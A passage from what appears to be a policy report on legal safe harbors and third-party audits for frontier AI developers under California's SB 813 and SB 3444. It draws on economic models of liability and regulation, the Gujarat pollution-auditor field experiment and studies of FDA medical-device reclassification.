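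#### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example cares only about effort and damages. If an accident would also cost it $500 million in lost customers, full immunity at level 1 would have the same effect as halved damages, and the developer would go on to level 2. Reputation therefore weakens the ceiling more for developers that expect to lose more business.

The example also assumes that full liability means strict liability. Under negligence, a court that knew all the figures would require level 3, and a developer at level 3 would owe nothing. The developer would still choose level 3, but its total cost would be $22 million instead of $47 million. It would therefore refuse immunity at level 4, which would cost it $40 million, while a developer under strict liability would accept. When negligence courts are accurate, a safe harbor cannot raise effort but can lower it substantially.

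### Combining a standard with liability

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general theory of choosing between lawsuits and rules in the early 1980s. The abstract of his *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually know more about their own operations, which favors lawsuits, but the chance that a firm couldn't pay or that victims wouldn't sue favors rules.

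Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned most of this into mathematics. In this model each firm knows how much harm, h, it could cause, while the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. A firm has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. Under liability, the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

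The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. In the example above, a developer with only $300 million would behave as if it expected to pay for 30 percent of the harm and would choose level 1.

The regulator doesn't know each firm's h, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, which makes safer firms spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

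Shavell then combined regulation with liability, so that every firm must meet the standard and remains liable for harm. Firms that could do a lot of harm go beyond the standard because they fear lawsuits, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safer firms unnecessary expense.

In his numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard falls to $70. Firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm then spend only the required $70, and the rest spend more. If assets are $70,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 65 percent, the best standard is $76. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50 percent, the best standard returns to $86.12, because liability is too weak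 to make any firm spend more than a sensible standard requires.

These results assume that a firm that meets the standard can still be liable, which Shavell noted was the general legal principle at the time. A safe harbor removes that liability. If meeting the $70 standard gave firms immunity, every firm would spend exactly $70, including those that could cause $100,000 of harm. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to at least $86.12, and the most dangerous firms would still do too little. A standard that works well as a minimum is therefore too low to be the condition for a safe harbor.

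The model does offer one argument for private certifiers. Liability is useful there partly because the regulator can't tell dangerous firms from safe ones. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a certifier could examine each one closely and set it a requirement suited to its risks. But the certifier would need to know about as much as the developer does, and the developer would have to be willing to share that information.

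Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. If the regulator knows from private information that the potential harm is $10,000 higher than firms expect, the best standard rises from $70 to $81, and liability still applies in addition to the standard. Government agencies might know more than developers about some AI risks, for example if they hold classified information about how terrorists try to build weapons. That would justify a higher standard for tests of weapons risks than for tests of risks that developers understand better than the government.

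### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Dean Ball's main complaint about negligence is that firms can't predict what courts will require. In the working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that this kind of uncertainty can lead a firm to take either too little care or too much.

Extra care makes harm less likely, which saves the firm money only if a court would have made it pay. A firm that might escape liability therefore gains less from extra care than society does, which pushes it toward taking too little. But extra care also makes a court less likely to find the firm careless. Under the usual rule, a careless firm pays for the entire harm, so even a small improvement in care can spare it a large bill. This pushes the firm toward taking too much care.

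In the worked example, a safe harbor can either reduce or raise a developer's effort. Suppose a developer thinks a court would certainly accept level 4, certainly reject level 2, and have an 80 percent chance of rejecting level 3. Level 3 has an expected cost of $42 million (22 + 0.8 × 25) and level 4 costs $40 million, so the developer chooses level 4. It spends $18 million more than at level 3 to prevent $5 million of expected harm. A safe harbor at level 3 would reduce its effort and make society better off. Suppose instead that juries hold developers liable half the time, whatever they did. The developer then chooses level 2, and a safe harbor at level 3 would raise its effort.

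Ball's description of inexpert juries that pick the richest defendant resembles the second case more than the first. If he is right, a demanding safe harbor would help, but an easy one would still do harm, because a developer in that position would drop from level 2 to level 1 if level 1 were enough for immunity.

Calfee and Craswell also examined the size of the penalty for narrowly missing the standard. If a careless firm had to pay only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, the penalty for a near miss would be close to zero, and a firm unsure of the standard would tend to do too little. Firms do too much only when a near miss is expensive. If an AI accident did $1 billion of damage, a near miss would be very expensive for a rich developer but not for one that would go bankrupt. Uncertainty about the standard could therefore make large companies overcautious and small ones careless.

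Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, took the analysis further in a working paper that preceded their 1990 article. A firm in their model minimizes

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is expected harm and R(x) is the firm's estimate of the chance that the court will demand more care than x. They proved that a firm does too little when uncertainty about the standard is large and too much when it is small. It also does too little when additional care is expensive, or when it expects courts to be much too lenient. Their example of large uncertainty is a new technology such as genetic engineering, where nobody can say at the time of the first accidents what care would have been appropriate. Frontier AI seems to fit that description well.

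They then added a minimum safety standard. The firm knows that a court won't accept less than the minimum, so it no longer sees a chance that low levels of care will be good enough. It takes more care, often more than the minimum. The best minimum is therefore lower than the care society ultimately wants. If firms were already doing too much, any minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later showed that the argument needs an extra premise, which they called mild.

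Kolstad and colleagues explicitly assumed that courts did not treat compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defense. In their model, the firm does more than the minimum because a court might still demand more. Under immunity, a court could not, and the firm would do exactly the minimum.

Some theory also supports the view that clarity by itself makes firms more careful. *Probabilistic Compliance* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*) reports in its abstract that lower uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that vagueness hurts a firm because it raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of whatever the firm does. They think this explains why large, well-advised companies accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

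If they are right, developers might accept a stricter condition for protection than the worked example suggests. But the condition would have to be clear, and the "heightened care" in the March 2025 version of SB 813 was not. A clear minimum without immunity would also provide part of the benefit, because developers would know which practices are certainly not enough.

### When a developer prefers not to know

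In the economic models so far, effort directly lowers risk. Testing, however, makes an AI model safer only if the developer acts on the result, and a bad result can cost the developer money.

In another invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a serious flaw, which would cause $300 million of expected harm if the model were released. A test that costs $1 million would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $100 million. Without the test, expected harm is $30 million. With it, the expected cost is $11 million ($1 million for the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying for the repair), so the developer ought to run the test.

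Under strict liability, the developer will run the test, because it would otherwise bear the $30 million itself. It will also run the test under negligence if courts treat the failure to test as careless. If it is liable only for dangers it knew about, it will skip the test, because an untested model costs it nothing and testing leads to an expected bill of $11 million.

SB 3444 and the early version of SB 813 come close to this last rule, because whether a developer loses protection usually depends on what it knew. Under SB 3444, a developer therefore has two reasons to skip a test that its protocol doesn't mention. The test no longer reduces its liability, and a bad result might cause it to lose the immunity it already has.

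A safe harbor can also solve this problem for the tests it lists. If the $1 million test is a condition of immunity, the developer can't stay ignorant of the flaw and keep its protection. Once it finds the flaw, releasing the model unrepaired would probably be reckless, so it has to repair the model or risk a $300 million bill. The developer would accept these terms if immunity were worth more than $11 million to it. The prediction is thus that developers will run the tests on the list, act on the results, and avoid looking for anything else. How good that outcome is depends on whether the list covers the flaws that matter, which is hard to ensure for a technology whose dangers are still unfamiliar.

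#### Forced disclosure

Rules that make a firm publish what it finds can have a similar effect. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a result they called paradoxical, that a seller will test its product and disclose the findings unless disclosure is mandatory.

In a hypothetical example, customers would pay $100 million in total for a product they knew to be good and $40 million for one they knew to be bad. Good and bad products are equally likely, so customers would pay $70 million for an untested one. A test costs $5 million.

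If the seller must publish any result it obtains, testing brings in $70 million on average, minus the $5 million cost of the test. The seller does better by not testing. Customers will believe it hasn't tested, because otherwise it would have had to publish the result.

If disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell a seller that never tested from one that tested and hid a bad result. Suppose they assume a silent seller never tested and pay $70 million for its product. Each seller would then test in secret, publish good results and hide bad ones, earning $80 million on average after paying $5 million for the test. Customers would soon learn to treat silence as bad news and pay a silent seller only $40 million. A seller that doesn't test then gets $40 million, while one that tests averages $65 million after the cost of the test. So the seller tests, even though it would have earned more,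 $70 million, under mandatory disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied the tradeoff this creates for the public. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information that firms hold, because customers can use it. But firms gather more information when they can keep bad news to themselves, so voluntary disclosure could be better overall. In the example, customers infer a bad result from a firm's silence, but they can't always do this. If they know that some firms don't test because it is too expensive, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of those.

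Polinsky and Shavell found the same tradeoff when firms are liable for negligence. The tradeoff disappears under strict liability because customers who expect full compensation for any injury don't care how risky the product is. Firms then have no reason to hide bad news or avoid learning it, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

These results depend on customers reacting to what they learn, so they don't fit the worst AI risks well. A company that buys access to a model may care much more about whether the model makes errors than about whether it could help a stranger build a weapon. If customers ignore a published danger, the developer loses no sales by publishing it and has less reason to avoid the test. It would still have some reason, because disclosure could bring lawsuits, bad press or a government response.

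SB 3444's transparency report combines mandatory disclosure with tests the developer chooses, and in these models that combination creates the danger. California's voluntary IVO audits could create the same problem. A rule that requires firms to run specific tests and publish the results removes the option of staying ignorant, at least for those tests.

### Choosing among certifiers

A certifier adds another party with its own interests. Suppose, in the first worked example, that two certifiers can both grant immunity, and one requires level 3 while the other requires level 1. The developer saves $17 million in effort by choosing the lenient certifier, so it would pay up to that much more in fees to do so. The strict certifier will lose its clients unless it relaxes its requirements. If the state demands at least level 2 from every certifier, all will end up at level 2.

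Preventing this would take an incentive that outweighs the $17 million. Customers could provide one if they would pay $20 million more for a model approved by the strict certifier, and so could the state if a lenient certifier risked losing its license and the income from it.

Economic models of certification often rely on customers to give sellers a reason to test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a seller that doesn't know its product's quality and chooses both the test and whether to reveal the result. In equilibrium, the seller picks the test and disclosure policy that make buyers' estimate of an undisclosed product's quality as low as possible. As a result, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, with a passing mark that is too low. A planner that raised the mark would give buyers better information and reduce spending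 on tests.

A stricter test can lead fewer sellers to pay for testing. Suppose a hundred products have values spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a test fails only the worst ten, a failed product is worth about 5 on average, so no seller wants buyers to suspect that its product failed. If the test fails the worst fifty, a failed product is worth about 25 on average. Showing no test result then does less damage, so fewer sellers feel forced to pay for a test.

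Another version of the paper, *Test Design*, considers a certifier with no competitors. This certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose for themselves, and fewer sellers take its test. This might suggest that legislators should license a single certifier. The California groups doubted whether any organization except Fathom could qualify under SB 813, but by that reasoning, having only one qualified organization would be an advantage.

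But this conclusion doesn't carry over to a safe harbor. The monopolist can charge for strictness because buyers value a strict certificate more. A statute that grants immunity to every certified model makes all certificates equally valuable in court. In the first worked example, a developer under full liability would bear $47 million without a certificate. It would therefore pay up to $25 million for a certificate that required level 3, and up to $42 million for one that required level 1. A monopolist that cared only about its income would demand level 1. Competition between certifiers would then mainly lower the fee, which would shift the savings from leniency to the developer.

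The result depends on whether a higher-quality certificate is worth more. Courts can make it worth more if they are allowed to examine what the certifier did, and SB 813 as signed lets them do this.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to use competition while keeping public control. The government would decide what outcomes regulation must achieve and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private firms, which would compete to find better ways of reaching those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would attract money and talent that government agencies can't, so that regulation could keep up with AI.

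Proponents of regulatory markets distinguish them from self-regulation because the government, not the companies, sets the outcomes. The March 2025 version of SB 813 included private regulators but did not require the government to set the outcomes. Regulatory markets also require companies to take part, so the government doesn't need to attract them with legal protection.

Their later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), concedes that such markets won't work in all circumstances. One obvious difficulty is that the government must be able to specify the outcome it wants and check whether a regulator has achieved it. It could count injuries caused by AI systems in cars. But for an accident that has never happened, such as the release of a weapon designed with an AI model's help, it would have to judge the precautions themselves, which is the job it hoped to delegate.

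Ball's framework also relies on competition. Its private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance, and the government could authorize any number of them. Competition on verification might produce better tests, but a certifier can also cut costs by checking less, and a developer that wants only the legal protection has no reason to object. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which suggests he doesn't expect competition alone to prevent one.

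#### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modeled how a government could pay private regulators so that they look hard for unsafe behavior. They simulated a market of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff, or it can save the money and catch no unsafe companies. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. The companies race to develop a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

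In the model, a company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its regulator is good. Players copy whichever strategies have been most successful and occasionally try something else, and the model calculates how often the market ends up in each state. The analysis focuses mainly on the "dilemma zone", in which society would prefer safe companies but competition pushes companies to be unsafe.

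In the first payment scheme, a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. In the second, called a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any regulator that missed unsafe behavior it should have caught.

The bounty fails because it gives a regulator nothing when its companies are safe. Suppose good tools cost a regulator 1 unit and the government's payment is 1.2 units. Companies that are safe only under good regulators see the good tools and behave, so the good regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while a lax regulator breaks even. Regulators then stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. With the vigilant payment, the good regulator has no unsafe companies to miss, so it collects 1.2 units and comes out 0.2 ahead. The lax regulator's companies are unsafe, so it loses the payment and ends up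 with nothing. In general, if lax regulators catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being good.

Even in the simulation, the vigilant payment didn't make every regulator good. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a good regulator misses too many of them, loses its payment too often and gives up. Regulators can also become complacent after companies have been safe for a while. A larger payment would keep more regulators vigilant, but it would also slow companies down when the risk is low and speed is worth more.

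The vigilant payment works only if the government can discover what private regulators missed. According to the paper, the scheme therefore requires the government to keep a strong capacity to monitor AI companies. A government without that capacity can pay only a flat fee, which has no effect on regulators' choices in the model. The fee rule in SB 813 as signed has a similar limit, because it stops a developer from paying for a favorable report but doesn't reward an IVO for looking harder. Under the March 2025 version, a certifier could have lost its designation after a certified model caused significant harm. That threat was closer to a vigilant incentive, though the government would have acted only after the harm occurred.

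The bounty result depends on companies being able to see how good a regulator is before they decide how to behave. If they couldn't, some would be unsafe under good regulators, and there would be bounties to collect. The assumption seems reasonable for AI audits, because a developer that answers an auditor's questions for weeks will learn how much the auditor understands. The paper expresses less confidence in its method, which has players learn by imitation, and notes that large AI companies may plan ahead more than that.

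The model also leaves out certifier shopping. It pairs each company with a regulator, and the company then decides only how safe to be. In a real market, an unsafe company could look for a lax regulator and pay it extra. In the model's main example, the good regulator earns only 0.2 units more than a lax one, so an extra payment slightly above that would make leniency more profitable again.

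## A field experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The vigilant payment in that simulation has a rough counterpart in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In 2010, they paid pollution auditors partly according to how closely their readings matched someone else's repeat measurements. The experiment compares auditors that factories picked with auditors that an outsider assigned, so it bears directly on certifier shopping.

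Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit every year or risk closure. They paid for the audit so they could keep operating, and it gave them no protection from lawsuits.

### The ordinary market

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the Board's own inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and filed a report with the Board. A plant with no report could lose its water and electricity, and one with a bad report could be fined or closed.

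The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plant chose the auditor and paid it directly, and the Board gave the reports only a cursory review because it considered them too unreliable to use.

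Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants in the ordinary market reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. The economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In their reports, auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit and only 7 percent above it. The economists then sent engineers, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same points. The engineers found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

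This bunching appeared in the auditors' reports but not in the second set of measurements. Without those measurements, it would look like a compliance ceiling, with plants cleaning up just enough to pass. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as just under the limit, perhaps because it cost less to write down an unremarkable number than to measure a low one. A cluster of certificates just above a passing mark is therefore weak evidence about effort unless someone independent has measured the same thing.

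Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off afterwards. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but not why an audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include.

### What the economists changed

The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

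- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

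More auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, and some also kept ordinary clients. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, so the economists could compare how the same firm behaved under two sets of incentives.

### What happened to the reports

The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year. The last row is in standard deviations, which measure how much readings vary from plant to plant.

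| Measure | Plant picks and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that auditors put at 75–100% of the particulate limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that re-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average shortfall of reported pollution against re-checks | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, though auditors under the new system still reported too many plants just under the limit. Over the two years, an audit firm that worked under both systems was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The same comparison for the gap between audits and re-checks points in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive. Leniency in the ordinary market therefore came largely from the terms on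 which auditors worked, since incompetence or a few crooked firms would have produced the same errors at both kinds of plant.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the estimate. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between half and two-thirds of its original size, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

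The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It hardly changed because the worst plants were so far over the limit. For one measure of organic waste in water, the limit is 30 milligrams per liter, and plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191 in the re-checks. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would take such a plant to about 148, a large reduction but still almost five times the limit.

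The reductions came from the plants the Board was most likely to penalize. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. When a plant was more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70 percent. Once the Board could expect accurate reports, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while the cleaner three-quarters barely changed.

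Honest auditing thus reduced harm, which is evidence that outside audits can do more than produce paperwork. But it gave plants already under the limit no reason to cut pollution further, and they didn't. The experiment provides little evidence on whether legal protection turns required tests into a ceiling, because the treatment changed neither the limit nor anyone's liability for damages.

The economists tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

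### Which change did the work

The economists introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If an auditor gets higher pay but nobody checks its work, it can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks do little if plants can still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

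The experiment offers some evidence on the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, exactly when accuracy pay began. The timing suggests that accuracy pay mattered, though something else could have changed then. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if an engineer had recently re-checked another of their clients, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

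Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who hires the auditor. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) varied who could hire and fire auditors in experimental markets, and found that auditors compromised their independence less often when investors held that power than when managers did. The subjects played for modest sums in an artificial market, but the result supports the view that the client's power over the auditor was one cause of the leniency in Gujarat.

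Money doesn't explain everything that auditors do. In the experiment reported in *Auditor independence, self-interested behavior and ethics*, subjects lost money if they said that another person's report disagreed with their own beliefs, but they didn't generally behave as pure profit-maximizers. The Gujarat market also had a few good auditors. Duflo and her co-authors suggest in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) that these firms survived by using their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator. Their clients incurred fewer costly penalties, and the better auditors seem to have earned more, though the estimates are imprecise. Some firms will evidently pay for a credible certificate if the regulator can tell it from a worthless one.

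MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that professionals' interests distort their judgment even when nobody is corrupt, and that auditors are especially exposed because their clients hire, pay and sometimes fire them. Much of the leniency in Gujarat consisted of made-up numbers, which a second measurement easily exposes, but a re-check is less likely to reveal bias in an audit that depends on judgment.

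### Was the ordinary market too easy to beat?

A critic on the blog gulzar05 (2015) called the ordinary market a "straw-man" and doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the audited firm selects and pays. He pointed out that random assignment was already common in some Indian states for small public works such as school buildings. But he credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the Board.

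The objection has some force, because a market in which auditors skip the measurements leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the same reforms might achieve less among auditors who already do the work. But neither the size of the effect nor the fall in pollution was obvious in advance, and the fall depended on the Board's willingness to punish. Duflo and colleagues also wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor.

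The Board approved a reformed scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the study. The new rules include random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. 3ie doesn't mention the accuracy bonus, which seems to have made reports more accurate in the second year. The economists had cautioned that results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

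### More inspections

During the audit experiment, the same team had the Board inspect some plants more often. This had only a weak effect on pollution, which *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes to poor targeting. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the team's simulations, inspections that the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the Board had poor information about pollution.

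Together, the two experiments suggest that auditors should be assigned at random but should choose where to look. Requiring a fixed number of extra tests from every AI developer would resemble the random inspections. Letting an auditor concentrate on the abilities it finds most worrying in a particular model would be closer to the Board's practice, but the auditor would need good information to do this well.

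### The fee rule in SB 813

In Gujarat's ordinary market, a plant could make the auditor's payment conditional on a clean report. SB 813's ban on result-based fees would prevent that, but a client could still hire a different auditor the next year. In Gujarat, the hope of repeat business was enough to make a reputation for leniency valuable to auditors.

The market rate that SB 813 allows may also be too low. In Gujarat, the market rate was about 60 percent of what a proper audit of a textile plant cost, because auditors who skipped the measurements had driven it down. In a similar market for AI audits, a cheap, superficial audit would look reasonably priced.

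The California law has other protections. In the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may not depend operationally on the assessed company or let it control the conclusions. The state's procedures for ending a designation must consider misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity. Gujarat could also strike off dishonest auditors, and its limit of three years with the same client is stricter than anything in SB 813. Those rules achieved little while nobody repeated the measurements. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to re-check an IVO's work, although the state could add this to the criteria it has yet to write.

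SB 813 also differs from the Gujarat scheme in letting developers decline an audit without penalty. Each year, about three in ten plants in the Gujarat sample filed no audit, some because they were exempt or had closed. The economists suspect that especially dirty plants in the ordinary market were among those that stayed out, even though they risked losing their electricity. Under SB 813, the developers with the most to hide may therefore never be audited, however honest the IVOs are.

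#### Where the comparison breaks down

The re-checks worked because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on those numbers. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon have no such limit, and their results depend on the tester's effort and skill. Two honest auditors might disagree, so a bonus for matching the second auditor's results could reward conventional testing over thorough testing. Other parts of an AI audit are easier to re-check. A second auditor could verify whether the developer ran the tests it described on the model version it released, and whether the published results match the records.

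Random assignment would also do less to break up close relationships between auditors and clients if there were only two or three AI auditors to draw from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for several hundred plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. SB 813 lets the developer choose its auditor, but this advice would apply if California adopted the separate November proposal for the state to assign auditors.

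A safe harbor would also raise the value of a lenient report. In Gujarat, the best and worst rates of pay differed by 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, a meaningful sum when an audit sold for less than $500. A developer that could escape damages for a large accident might offer an auditor far more than any bonus the state would pay for accuracy. The signed version of SB 813 keeps that temptation fairly small because an audit counts only as evidence. The March 2025 version would have made a certificate a complete defense.

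## What happened when legal protection was granted or withdrawn

The Gujarat experiment changed who hired the auditor but not anyone's exposure to lawsuits. Legislatures, courts and agencies have sometimes changed that exposure for one group of firms or professionals and not for a similar group, and economists treat these changes as natural experiments. They check that outcomes in the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. If the trends then diverge, the change in the law is the likely cause. The method is weaker than random assignment because officials usually had a reason for choosing one group over the other.

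### Medical devices that lost a defense

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to register their facilities. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a survey of mostly young companies, this cost $24 million on average. A new type of Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and the FDA-related work for such a device averaged about $75 million.

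Federal clearance lets a company sell a Class II medical device. In the early 1990s it often protected the company from lawsuits too, because courts held that clearance overrode the state law under which patients sue. Class I devices have no clearance, so their makers did not have this defense.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied dozens of device types that the FDA moved down from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Reclassification ended both the requirement to get clearance and the legal defense that came with it. Rogers compared these device types with similar ones that the FDA hadn't moved, and used two other comparison groups as a check.

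Hospitalizations linked to the deregulated devices were 61 to 71 percent lower than expected from the comparisons, whereas injuries should have risen if clearance had been keeping patients safe. Deaths were 40 to 70 percent lower, though Rogers calls that estimate only suggestive. The chance that at least one of a year's new patents for a device type mentioned safety roughly doubled, from about 5 percent.

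Rogers's explanation is close to the logic of a compliance ceiling. A maker that met the FDA's requirement gained nothing in court by making its device safer until the defense ended.

Differences between large and small firms support this account. A small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy, so losing the defense should affect it less. Among the largest firms in the sample, the chance of producing at least one safety-related invention rose by more than 150 percent. Smaller firms responded less, and their injury records improved less.

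A later reclassification points the same way. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. By then the courts had mostly stopped treating ordinary Class II clearance as a defense, so the change removed the clearance requirement without reducing makers' legal protection. Rogers found no significant change in injuries, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years.

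The FDA has also made a change similar to a legislature making a safe harbor easier to enter. On its own initiative, it moved 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Their makers faced a lighter requirement but kept their protection. Compared with similar devices, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25. Comparisons with two other groups showed increases of about the same size, but these were too imprecise to rule out chance. Deaths and life-threatening events showed no consistent change. Submissions of new products roughly quadrupled, so hospitalizations may have risen simply because more patients were using these devices. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to counts of medical procedures, too few to adjust for use.

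| Reclassification | Check before sale | Protection from lawsuits | Reported serious harm, against similar devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Removed | Lost | Lower |
| Class II to I, 2015 | Removed | Already mostly gone | No detectable change |
| Class III to II | Lightened | Kept | No consistent change, perhaps more hospitalizations |

#### How far to trust the device results

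Injuries were rare before the 1996 and 1998 changes, when the device types that were later deregulated averaged 0.14 reported hospitalizations a year each. Rogers's preferred estimate is that deregulation lowered that figure by 1.77. Since the figure can't fall below zero, reports about the comparison devices must have risen steeply, and the deregulated devices avoided most of the increase.

Reports climbed partly because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first reclassification. Rogers acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the early improvement. But reports from people other than manufacturers, which did not have this expansion in coverage, also fell. Recalls, which the FDA records separately, eventually dropped by about half. That drop began only around seven years after reclassification, which fits the time needed to design safer products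 but also allows for other causes.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the defense for Class II devices generally. Rogers relies on that ruling to explain why the 2015 change made no difference to liability. If the ruling took effect quickly, the makers of devices that the FDA moved in 1998 had little protection left to lose, and something else would have to explain part of their improvement.

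The FDA also picked devices with good injury records, so the results apply to products that were already fairly safe. The age of a device type seems to matter too. Rogers compared the change in the share of reports that were serious with how long each device type had existed. For moves from Class II to Class I, the fitted line crossed zero at about 63 years, so older types tended to become safer after reclassification and younger ones more dangerous. For moves from Class III to Class II, it crossed at about 30 years. These ages are rough, and Rogers used a language model to help date the devices, but the pattern makes sense because a check before sale is most useful while people are still discovering how a product fails. Lawsuits worked well in place of such checks for old products, whereas frontier AI models are very new.

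After devices moved from Class II to Class I and lost protection, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent, and prices for the procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent. Dean Ball points to manufacturers that struggled to buy insurance because lawsuits were unpredictable, but these firms entered the market despite the loss of protection. The move also freed them from the cost of clearance, so the figures don't isolate the effect of lawsuits.

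### Doctors and the legal standard of care

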